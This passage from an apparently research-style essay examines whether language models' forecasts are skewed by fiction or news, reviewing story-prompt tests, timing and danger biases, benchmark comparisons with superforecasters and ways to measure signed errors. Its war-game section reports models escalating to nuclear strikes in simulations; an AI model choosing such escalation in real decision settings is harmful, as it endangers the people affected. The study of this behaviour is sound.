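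GPT-4 may also have had access to some of the results. To address this, Pham and Cunningham finished the Oscars test before OpenAI gave most paying users web access, and used GPT-3.5, which had the same official cutoff, for comparison. In May 2024, they repeated the experiments with versions trained on more recent data, and accuracy rose to 100% in many cases. They took this as a sign that the earlier versions had not been trained on the answers.

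That check is less reassuring for the three awards on which GPT-4 had already scored 97% or more. GPT-3.5 is also a different model, so its mistakes cannot show what GPT-4 was trained on. Kong and colleagues point out that models sometimes give specific information about events after their stated cutoffs. But if GPT-4 were only reproducing results from its training data, it should have done better on best picture.

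*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) had already given some reason to doubt that asking for a story about the future would produce a real forecast. It tentatively suggested that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. If so, asking for a story would increase the influence of fiction on the answer.

### Later tests of story prompts

A larger test had the opposite result. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions about events in the second half of 2024, using two kinds of prompt with the same news articles. One asked for careful reasoning and a probability. The other asked for a film script, set the day after the question's deadline, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened and what probability their models had given it.

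The script was worse for 11 of the 12 models on the main set of 334 questions. The table shows the Brier scores of four of them (lower is better).

| Model | Direct prompt | Script |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

On the other 130 questions, for which Lu collected the news as each question opened, the script produced worse forecasts for 10 of the 12 models. These models are now old, but they were newer than those in the Oscars test and seldom refused to answer directly. With few refusals to get around, the story had no clear advantage.

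The script also had to be under 150 words, while the direct prompt told the model to consider base rates and set out arguments on both sides. The word limit left much less room for reasoning, which could explain the worse scores even if fiction had no influence.

The script prompt also stated that the forecasters were "NEVER wrong". Lu added this because models sometimes wrote scenes in which the two men admitted a mistake, so that the forecast depended on the plot. With this prompt, the two Claude models became much too cautious, giving about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. The added instruction might have been expected to produce extreme probabilities instead, and a preference for clear endings would not produce this caution either.

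A fairer comparison would give both prompts the same space for reasoning and report signed errors as well as Brier scores, separately for good and bad outcomes.

Changes in wording usually matter less than this. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), most prompts made little difference to accuracy. A prompt for reasoning with conditional odds reduced accuracy, although an expert forecaster had written it.

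### Do models expect events too early?

The best available evidence on timing shows that models predict events will happen later than they do. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models when particular scientific advances would become public. The models' median predictions ranged from 4 months late for Llama 3.3 to 26 months late for GPT-4o, with GPT-5.4 at 6.5 months late. AI agents also tend to overestimate how long their own tasks will take.

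However, the advances in this test had all happened by March 2026, which makes almost any forecaster's predictions look too late. Suppose each advance is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years, and a forecaster sensibly predicts year five, the midpoint. If researchers check after two years and score only the advances that have arrived, those will have taken one year on average, so the forecast will look four years too late. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* shows the same problem in a simulation, where grading only the questions that had already closed made even perfect forecasts look too low.

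Wu and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions with a deadline, such as whether a method would achieve a certain result by December 2025. A model that expects unresolved matters to be settled on time should lean towards "yes". Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.4 did, but most of the other models leaned towards "no". When GPT-5.4 had to supply its own dates, however, it chose ones that were too late. Naming a deadline may make an event seem due, though GPT-5.4 may instead have a general tendency to answer "yes".

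Neither format is a good test of whether a model expects tidy endings, because neither separates a clear failure from a matter that is still open. Researchers could ask for the probabilities of three outcomes for a treaty by June: the two sides have signed it, they have formally abandoned it, or they are still negotiating. They would wait until every deadline had passed before scoring any answers. A model that expected tidy endings would assign too low a probability to continuing talks.

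If models did expect events too early, they could have learned this from people's forecasts as well as from fiction. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) found that Metaculus forecasters gave inflated probabilities to events that could happen at any time before a deadline, and attributed this to people's preferences about time. Most of the forecasts were for less than a year ahead.

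## Do models overrate dramatic dangers?

Most stories put their characters in danger, even the ones that end happily. A model that learned from thrillers how often disaster strikes would overestimate the risk of murders, shipwrecks and epidemics. So would a model that learned from newspapers, because journalists also favor unusual events. An exaggerated estimate of danger is therefore weak evidence of a fiction bias unless news coverage can be ruled out as the cause.

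### Tornadoes and asthma

The classic test of whether people overrate dramatic dangers is *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), in which Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues questioned Americans about 41 causes of death. Some participants judged which of two causes was more common. Others learned the yearly death toll of one cause, such as about 50,000 for car accidents, and estimated the tolls of the rest. People thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. They judged accidents about as deadly as disease, which killed about 15 times as many.

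Apart from any effect of drama, people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, as anyone who is unsure and gives middling answers will. They also gave vivid causes higher estimates than undramatic causes that killed similar numbers. In the 1978 data, people underestimated the number of homicides because they underestimated nearly all common causes, but they still ranked homicide above diabetes, which killed about twice as many people. The usual summary, repeated in *CogBias* (2026), is that people overestimate memorable hazards such as plane crashes and homicides, which is wrong about homicides in these data.

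News coverage is one likely reason. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic (1979) counted reports of deaths in two American newspapers. Disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, yet the papers carried about three times as many articles about homicide as about disease. Films distort causes of death too, so the human results do not show how much of the influence comes from news and how much from fiction.

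Nobody appears to have published the same test on language models, so there are no figures for how they would rank tornadoes and asthma. Researchers would need to adapt the test, because a model may recall the official mortality table. They could ask about risks that no well-known table lists, such as deaths on a particular kind of trip, and calculate the true rates from raw records. They would also need to compare dramatic dangers with undramatic ones that have similar true rates, since Zhu and Griffiths found that models, like people, overestimate small probabilities.

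Researchers could separate the influence of news from that of fiction by testing dangers that are common in only one of them. Quicksand, poisoned drinks and amnesia after a blow to the head are common in stories but rare in the news. Crowd crushes, carbon monoxide leaks and coach crashes are reported in the news but seldom appear in novels. If a model overrated the risk of quicksand but judged the risk of coach crashes correctly, fiction would be the more likely cause.

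Malberg and colleagues ran a narrower test, asking models for the probability of an outcome with and without a recent example of it in the prompt. If models gave a higher probability with the example, that would show that they respond to whatever the prompt emphasizes, but it wouldn't show what they learned about danger from their training text. The higher probability might also be justified, since a recent burglary on a street is some evidence that burglars are active there.

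The model in *MedJev* greatly overestimated hospital patients' risk of dying compared with real outcomes. This may reflect a bias toward dramatic dangers, but the model overestimated the risk in almost every risk group, so there may be another cause.

### Questions made from the news

To measure errors about danger, researchers need many questions with known answers. One easy way to get them is to have a language model read news articles and write questions that someone might have asked before the events. Paleka and colleagues point out that this method produces too many questions about events that happened. An article about schools closing in Nevada leads to a question with the answer "yes", but hardly anyone writes an article about schools staying open in Washington, so the matching question with the answer "no" rarely appears.

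The questions also contain details that people could know only in hindsight. One was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster would have given that a tiny probability, but the answer was "yes". Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the questions in the same dataset are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they call this estimate subjective.

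Selection of this kind can hide a forecaster's tendency to exaggerate danger. Suppose 1,000 streets each have a 1% chance of a gruesome discovery this month, and ten of them have one. Reporters cover those ten, and a model turns the articles into ten questions, all with the answer "yes". A forecaster who correctly gives each street a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives each street a 5% chance scores 0.90 and looks better. Training a model on such questions could teach it to exaggerate danger.

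To test how much a question's wording reveals about its answer, Paleka and colleagues also trained a small language model from 2021 to answer such questions without any articles about the events. On questions with four options, it was right up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a similar site, it was right only 55% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* had tried to fix the imbalance by adding altered questions with the opposite answer, but many of the questions were still too specific.

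News can also leave out bad outcomes. Once a company has closed, its revenue later that year will be zero, but reporters write less about the company, so nobody generates a question about that revenue. Questions made from news can therefore include too many sudden disasters and too few quiet failures.

### Adding news to the prompt

News can also affect a forecast directly, when a user or a search tool puts it in the prompt. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on 150 questions from Metaculus, Manifold and the betting site Polymarket. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are all now old. They answered each question with and without up to ten news extracts from before the question was created. The table shows the four models' average accuracy in each field, calculated from the published figures.

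| Field | Without news | With news | Models that improved | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 4 | 0 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 3 | 1 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 2 | 2 |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 0 | 3 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 0 | 3 |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 1 | 3 |

Each field had only 25 questions, so one changed answer moves a model's accuracy by four points. Across all six fields, average accuracy fell only slightly, from 64% without news to 62% with it.

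Karkar and Chopra traced some of the new errors to rumours and recent events. When they asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model correctly answered "no" with 85% confidence. After reading headlines from April and May that called such a rise likely, it answered "yes" with 65% confidence. After reading about record highs, the model also switched from a correct "no" to "yes" when asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on June 13. Other errors did not involve dramatic events. One model correctly identified MATS as an academic programme until it read articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show.

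In the tariff and share examples, the news led the models to overestimate the chance of a striking event. Fiction is not needed to explain these errors, because the models had answered correctly before they saw the headlines. But Karkar and Chopra picked these cases to illustrate errors, and accuracy figures do not show whether a wrong estimate was too high or too low. The study therefore does not show how often news makes models overestimate such events.

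### Reports from a war

*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, July 2026) did measure the direction of models' errors, for one conflict. It used 111 questions about Ukraine from Polymarket, where the price of a bet on "yes" serves as a probability. Sixty-five were about whether one side would control a particular place by a certain date, and 46 were about diplomacy. Three models predicted the price up to seven days ahead. In one version, they were given only a description of the market and recent price data. In another, they also received a price chart, English-language news, a war map and traders' comments.

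The models' forecasts of Russian captures averaged 2.0 percentage points above the market price with the basic information and 3.4 points above it with the English material. The increase was 2.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.4 for GPT-5-mini and 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the Flash increase could be chance. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the bias in all three models but made their diplomatic forecasts worse. The English material did not harm the diplomatic forecasts, so the problem seems specific to questions about territory.

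Market prices overestimated the chance of a Russian capture by 3.5 points on average, and only 3 of the 65 territorial questions ended in "yes". If the models' forecasts were 3.4 points above those prices, they were about 7 points too high.

When the English material raised a model's forecast of a capture, the change was in the wrong direction 64% to 72% of the time. A fourth model did no better, even though its training data already covered the outcomes, and Khandoga and colleagues conclude that the distortion comes mainly from the text. This evidence is weaker than it looks because nearly all of these prices had to fall to zero by the deadline, so even random increases would have been wrong more than half the time.

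The models' written reasoning contains the phrase "if Russia succeeds" 60 times and never contains "if Ukraine succeeds." A question about a Russian capture naturally makes Russia the subject, so the imbalance may not come from fiction conventions, even though it resembles a story with a single main character.

News is a much better explanation than fiction for the extra 1.4 points, because the models stayed the same and only the prompt changed. Traders' comments may have contributed, since the traders also overestimated captures. The 2.0 points that appeared without the English material are harder to explain. They could come from war reporting or war stories in the training text, or from something else.

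### Nuclear weapons in war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had five models run eight invented countries in a war simulation for 14 turns, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from disarmament to nuclear attack. All five models, which are now long out of date, escalated early on. In a neutral scenario that began without any attack, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and 7% for GPT-4's base model.

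The base model's high rate of nuclear attacks may mean only that it followed the instructions poorly, although it seems to fit the idea that base models learn from stories to expect drama and that post-training then suppresses it. Two of the 27 actions were nuclear attacks, so a model choosing at random would also use them about 7% of the time. Rivera and colleagues note that the base model spread its choices much more evenly than the other models did.

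The base model did borrow from films. When the prompt asked for its private reasoning, it once reproduced the opening text of *Star Wars*, about rebel spaceships and the Death Star, but then chose a defence agreement and peace negotiations. Another time it addressed its plan to "Morpheus", the name of a character in *The Matrix*, and chose arbitration and sharing intelligence. Rivera and colleagues also quote three of the reasons the model gave for launching a full nuclear attack, and none refers to a film. One was "I just want to have peace in the world." The researchers warn that such statements probably do not reveal why a model made its choice. The film references show that a base model can bring fiction into a strategy exercise, but not that fiction caused the attacks.

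Rivera and colleagues told three chat models that the exercise was purely a simulation, and average escalation did not change significantly. If the models had been escalating because they thought they were in a story, being told that nothing was real might have made them bolder. The result is only weak evidence against that explanation, though, because a model that already treated the game as fiction would not change either.

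In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options for yielding, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender.

Full-scale nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it deliberately in one case, and the other two came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's nuclear-level move with a more extreme one. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises this rule and the headlines the study generated.

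### Why the models escalated

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the strategic writing that models learn from. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer authors have written about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they keep their doubts private. A model would learn mainly from the public version. Rivera and colleagues had suggested a similar cause. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing a model's training data.

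The design of the games could also explain much of the models' behavior. Payne's rules gave territory to whichever side chose the more extreme action, and a player with enough territory won. A threat to destroy cities had its full effect only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. The prompts added pressure. According to one, the side that struck first would probably survive, and another included the statement that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, although the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

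*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which models mostly avoided escalation. The models played two nuclear powers in a border dispute and set their own aims. They found ways out of the crisis, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. This fits Rivera and colleagues' finding that removing the countries' goals significantly reduced violent actions by GPT-3.5, though not clearly by the other models. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in that models described moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu, so League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model to find out.

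Payne's prompts also somewhat resembled a film script. They cast one leader as a young, charismatic president and the other as a cunning premier "prone to dramatic gestures". A model that plays the premier well should act dramatically, whatever probability it would give to a real nuclear war. Payne argues that the Cold War setting did not dictate the results, because each model kept its own style whichever leader it played. That shows the roles do not explain the differences between models, but the same two characters appeared in every game, so they could still have made all of the models more aggressive.

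Models can also follow a plot from real history. League and Dawson found that in a set of Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier.

Game design is the best supported of these explanations, because changing the goals changed how the models behaved. It can explain the escalation without any influence from fiction or news coverage, though a model that treats the exercise as a drama might escalate further.

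### Choosing war and predicting it

A model that escalates may be underrating the danger rather than overrating it, because a leader who expects a nuclear strike to bring retaliation has a strong reason not to launch one. In Payne's games, each model also predicted its opponent's next move, so the predictions can be compared with the actual moves. The scale for moves ran from 0, for a return to pre-crisis positions, to 1,000, for full nuclear war, with negative values for concessions.

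| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Average signed error when predicting the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | +6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | +55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | −43 |

Only Gemini's error is clearly positive, whereas all three should be if models generally overrated dramatic dangers. Claude used nuclear weapons in the largest share of its games, yet its predictions were almost unbiased. GPT-5.2 expected its opponents to be calmer than they were. But the models faced different opponents, which could explain some of the difference between their errors. GPT-5.2 was by far the calmest player in games without a deadline, so a model that always predicted a middling move would have overestimated GPT-5.2's aggression and underestimated that of the others.

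No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so researchers have no base rate against which to check a model's probability of one. Border clashes and trade disputes are common enough to have base rates. A test could describe the same past disputes as news reports, as openings of thrillers and as plain lists of facts, with names and dates removed so that the model could not recall the outcome. Fiction would be the better explanation for an overestimate if only the thriller version raised the forecast of violence above the true rate, but there would be no reason to single out fiction if the news version raised it just as much.

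## Do forecasting records show the errors that fiction would predict?

Models have answered thousands of forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known, and the best AI systems score about as well as the best human forecasters. They could not score that well if they made very large errors on every kind of question. Fiction could still be causing smaller errors, or large ones on the few questions that resemble a story.

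### Models against the best human forecasters

The best-known comparison of language models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from databases of regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics.

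In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 on the Brier score. The paper projected that models would catch up in November. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that they probably already had. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. On the overall score, the differences between the superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were not statistically significant.

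Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. They normally do better by discussing questions and revising their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the different questions becomes less reliable over time, and it has announced a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

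Metaculus uses current human forecasts. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared a team of ten leading bots with ten of its professional forecasters, the Pros, on 99 questions. The Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

The bots' average score relative to the Pros was −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the summer tournament. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% less. Neither gap in 2026 was statistically significant, though four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in the summer.

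Bots have also done well against the public in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that they held five of the top ten places.

Most of these entries are specialised systems that search for news and combine several forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. Someone who asks a chat model about their new restaurant may therefore get a worse forecast than the tournament results suggest.

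### How much error a good score can hide

Suppose an event has a true probability *p* and a model forecasts *f*. Weighting the two possible outcomes by their probabilities gives the expected Brier score:

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The term *p*(1 − *p*) reflects chance, and even a perfect forecaster cannot avoid it. The term (*f* − *p*)² measures the model's own error.

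| Error in the forecasts | Added to the average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 5 points on every question | 0.0025 |
| 10 points on every question | 0.0100 |
| 30 points on every question | 0.0900 |
| 20 points on one question in ten | 0.0040 |

An error of 30 points on every question would be impossible to miss, because it would add more to a model's Brier score than the superforecasters' entire score on market questions, which *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) puts at 0.083. But an error of 10 points on every question would have explained only part of the 0.017 gap in January. If fiction affected only one question in ten, an error of 20 points on those questions would barely change the overall score.

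Even if models' forecasts match superforecasters' exactly, both could be wrong in the same direction. If both overestimated the probability of good outcomes by 10 percentage points, comparing them would not reveal the error.

The Metaculus results also do not rule out a modest bias. If the Pros correctly gave a set of events a 50% chance and the bots gave them 60%, the bots' expected score would be 100 × (½ ln 1.2 + ½ ln 0.8), or about −2. That is well within the 95% confidence interval for the spring result, which ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

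Breaking the Brier score into components does not show whether forecasts are too high or too low either. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses the Murphy decomposition, which separates how well probabilities match observed frequencies, how well forecasts distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, and how evenly the outcomes divide. A consistent bias worsens the match with frequencies, but the decomposition squares the gap between the two, so it treats overestimates and underestimates alike.

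### Forecasts that follow the market

For each market question, ForecastBench's standard prompt includes a market price from ten days before the forecast is due. A model that copies this price will repeat the market's errors, and any bias it learned from fiction will not show. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

Dominus calculated how much the price helps. The table uses ForecastBench's Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better.

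| Forecasts on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, who also saw the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. None was significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) used 25 rounds of ForecastBench and reached a similar conclusion about the leading models.

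Dominus warns that a forecast close to the market price does not prove the price was copied, since a good forecaster may reach the same number independently. But some systems use prices openly. An earlier Cassi system compared its forecast with the price and let a model reconsider if the two were far apart. According to Bastani and colleagues, this improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01, about as much as removing a 10-point error from every question.

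A model that relies on market prices could also copy a market's overreaction to dramatic news. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted sharply to imply that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment says its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. A model that followed the futures prices would have made the market's error even if its training data had contained no fiction.

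Forecasts made without the market price are therefore a better test of fiction's influence. ForecastBench has run its own models on the same questions with and without the price, producing 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts. If the models were too optimistic only without the price, that would mean the price had been masking their own bias.

### Sorting the questions by good and bad news

A test for happy-ending bias would compare how much models over- or underestimate the probability of "yes" when it is the good outcome and when it is the bad one. No published analysis of resolved forecasting questions appears to do this. Forecasting benchmarks record real results but don't label which outcome is good. Cho and Koshiyama wrote scenarios with such labels, but there are no real results to compare the forecasts with.

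In the example below, each event has a true chance of 50%.

| Question | "Yes" is | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the ceasefire last until June? | Good | 70% | 70% |
| Will the new vaccine win approval? | Good | 70% | 70% |
| Will the airline go bankrupt? | Bad | 70% | 30% |
| Will the dam overflow? | Bad | 70% | 30% |
| **Signed error towards "yes"** | | **+20** | **0** |
| **Signed error towards the good outcome** | | **0** | **+20** |

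Model C's forecasts lean towards "yes" whatever the question describes, including disasters. Model D's forecasts lean towards good outcomes, but they average exactly 50%, so a researcher who measured only the lean towards "yes" would find no bias. Both models have an expected Brier score of 0.29.

Researchers should average the errors on good and bad questions separately before combining them. If "yes" were the good outcome in eight of ten questions, a simple average would make Model C appear 12 points too optimistic (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20), even though it is not biased toward good outcomes.

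The two groups should also contain events with similar chances. Otherwise, a model that pulls every answer towards 50% will look pessimistic if most of the bad events are rare and most of the good ones are common.

Many questions would need a third label, for outcomes that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. An election result is good for one party and bad for another, and few people care whether a share price ends the week above a certain number. These questions are still useful as a control, because a bias towards happy endings would not explain a model's lean towards "yes" on them.

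The analysis doesn't have to be large or expensive. For a model with a Brier score of 0.18, about 560 independent questions, half about good outcomes and half about bad ones, would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point bias towards good outcomes. Spiro used 568 Metaculus questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* and paid about $20 to $30 to run three models on them. Many of those questions probably have no clearly good answer, so a researcher would need to start with a larger set to find 560 that do.

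### A lean towards "yes"

Published results show that older models lean towards "yes". In one of the first reports, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked 12 models 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament. The average forecast was significantly above 50%, although the outcomes were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no". With so few questions, the share of "yes" outcomes could easily have been 9 percentage points higher or lower by chance.

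Spiro's larger sample gives stronger evidence. The three models had calibration errors of 11.5, 7.9 and 14.9 points, almost the same as their signed errors of about 12, 7 and 14 points, so the models must have overestimated the probability of "yes" at most levels of confidence.

This lean explains only a small part of the models' inaccuracy. Subtracting a model's average signed error from all its forecasts would lower its Brier score by the square of that error. For GPT-4o, that is a reduction of 0.118², or about 0.014, from 0.183 to 0.169. The Metaculus community scored 0.084 on the same questions. Most of the gap between GPT-4o and the community came from the model's poorer judgment about which events would happen.

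The models may also have known some of the answers, because Spiro ran them in 2025 on questions resolved from 2019 onwards. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as possible leaks because all three models got them right with at least 95% confidence. Knowing the answers would make the lean look smaller than it is. Dropping the flagged questions would also bias the estimate, because it removes only questions that the models got right.

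A model can lean towards "yes" without a bias towards hope or drama. People tend to write forecasting questions about possible changes, and most of those changes do not happen. About 70% of questions on Metaculus's main feed resolve as "no", so a model that had no relevant information and always answered 45% would lean towards "yes" by 15 points. Spiro's prompt did not mention this pattern. Metaculus tells its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". It also asks them for a brief scenario in which the answer is "yes" and one in which it is "no", so that each story is weighed against an opposing one.

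A habit of agreeing is a less convincing explanation, because the models in Braun's tests leaned towards "no" on survey-style questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* describes an earlier method that could help separate the two explanations. The method gives a model an input with no content and records which answer it prefers. A preference for "yes" on such an input could not come from beliefs about real events.

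The bias may also depend on how much probability a model gives an event. Lu found that models were fairly well calibrated when they gave an event less than a 10% chance but overconfident when they rated it likely. GPT-4.1's forecasts were close to the actual frequencies up to about 70%, then became much too high. Qwen3-32B gave near-certain forecasts for a group of events, only half of which happened. Models could produce this pattern by giving too much weight to either good stories or the news.

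*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports results from the benchmark Prophet Arena, where strong models had calibration errors of 5 points or less and weaker ones 6 to 20 points. Since a model's average signed error can't be larger than its calibration error, the strong models' probabilities were too high or too low by at most about 5 points on average. But like Model D, these models could still have given good outcomes much too high a probability and bad outcomes much too low a probability.

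### Results by topic

Spiro also reports signed errors by topic for the models and the Metaculus community, and splits the community's errors by whether a question resolved before or after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. All figures are in percentage points, and a positive number means the forecasts gave "yes" too much probability.

| Topic | Questions before / after | Models | People, before | People, after |
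|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |

The models' errors were smallest in geopolitics, where they might have been largest if the models had learned from thrillers to expect wars and coups. This is only weak evidence against a bias towards dramatic events, because geopolitical questions also cover treaties and elections. The large error in technology could come from stories about brilliant inventors or from companies' promises about their products. It is also very uncertain, because with only 24 questions, chance alone could move it by about 16 points in either direction.

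More recent forecasts about AI have erred in the opposite direction. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI solved one in September. This is weak evidence by itself, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but Alexander describes it as part of a pattern of underestimating AI progress. A general tendency to expect dramatic breakthroughs would have led forecasters to overestimate progress.

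Accuracy by topic is easier to find than signed error, but it is less useful for detecting bias from fiction. Nearly all of the models in Lu's tests had better Brier scores on politics than on economics. They may have understood politics better, or the political questions may have been easier.

Lu's main comparison with experts sets their score of 0.023 against 0.135 for OpenAI's o3, but 0.023 appears to be the experts' median score across questions. Their average was 0.157, worse than o3's, although they answered only some of the same questions. The size of an occasional large miss barely affects a median, and rare disasters are where such misses would occur.

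### Did models inherit their errors from people?

Across the five topics, the models' errors correlated with the community's at 0.87 before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro argues that people could not have copied the earlier errors from ChatGPT, so the models must have learned them from what people wrote. Spiro also suggests that forecasters may later have noticed the models' overconfidence about technology and corrected for it.

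These correlations are very weak evidence, because each is based on only five pairs of numbers. The first narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053), and the second is far from it (*p* = 0.65). Chance could easily explain the change between them (*p* = 0.92).

The comparison is also flawed because both sets of errors depend on the same outcomes. Suppose ten inventions each have a 50% chance of reaching the market, and by bad luck only three do. Two forecasters who correctly gave each invention 50% would both have a signed error of +20 points, even though neither inherited that error from the other. Spiro's finding that the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77 has the same weakness, because forecasters who knew the true odds would make identical errors.

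Shared outcomes could also explain why the match with people disappeared. Spiro gives one figure per topic for the models. If that figure covers all the questions, about three-quarters of the questions behind it resolved before ChatGPT's release. The models would then share most of their lucky and unlucky outcomes with the earlier human forecasts and few with the later ones. The correlation could fall even if people forecast the same way as before.

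The community leaned towards "yes" on questions from before ChatGPT, so this lean is not unique to machines. Its average error, weighted by the number of questions in each topic, was about +7 points on those questions and almost zero on later ones.

If models did inherit this error, they could have learned it from fiction, company announcements, news articles or people's own mistaken predictions. Fiction could also have influenced models indirectly, by shaping the expectations of the people who wrote those other texts. To identify fiction as a direct source, researchers would need to test models on topics that fiction portrays differently from other text, such as quicksand.

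### Questions with little room for a plot

Forecasting benchmarks contain few such subjects. In Prophet Arena, 76% of the events were in sports, 8% in entertainment and 7% in politics. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), where models traded on the prediction market Kalshi, most of the contracts that settled were about the weather, such as daily temperatures and rainfall. A model that believed heroes always survive could still forecast the weather accurately.

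Sport has familiar plots, such as the underdog's victory and the champion's comeback. If models learned to expect these, they should give underdogs too high a chance of winning. Researchers could check this with existing data, although a model's average lean towards answering "yes" would not show whether it overrates underdogs.

Many ForecastBench questions leave little room for fiction conventions to affect a forecast. The database questions are mostly about figures such as share prices and economic statistics. Dominus found that about half of the market questions had a market price within 5 points of 0% or 100%. A model that sees a price of 98% can base its forecast on that price instead of on how a story would end.

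ForecastBench's questions about armed conflict are a more promising test. The benchmark generates them automatically from ACLED, a database of violent events around the world. Unlike questions written from articles, they don't depend on which events made the news. If models overrated dramatic dangers, their forecasts of violence should be too high on average. The published ForecastBench reports give accuracy for database questions as a whole, but they don't report whether the ACLED forecasts were too high or too low.

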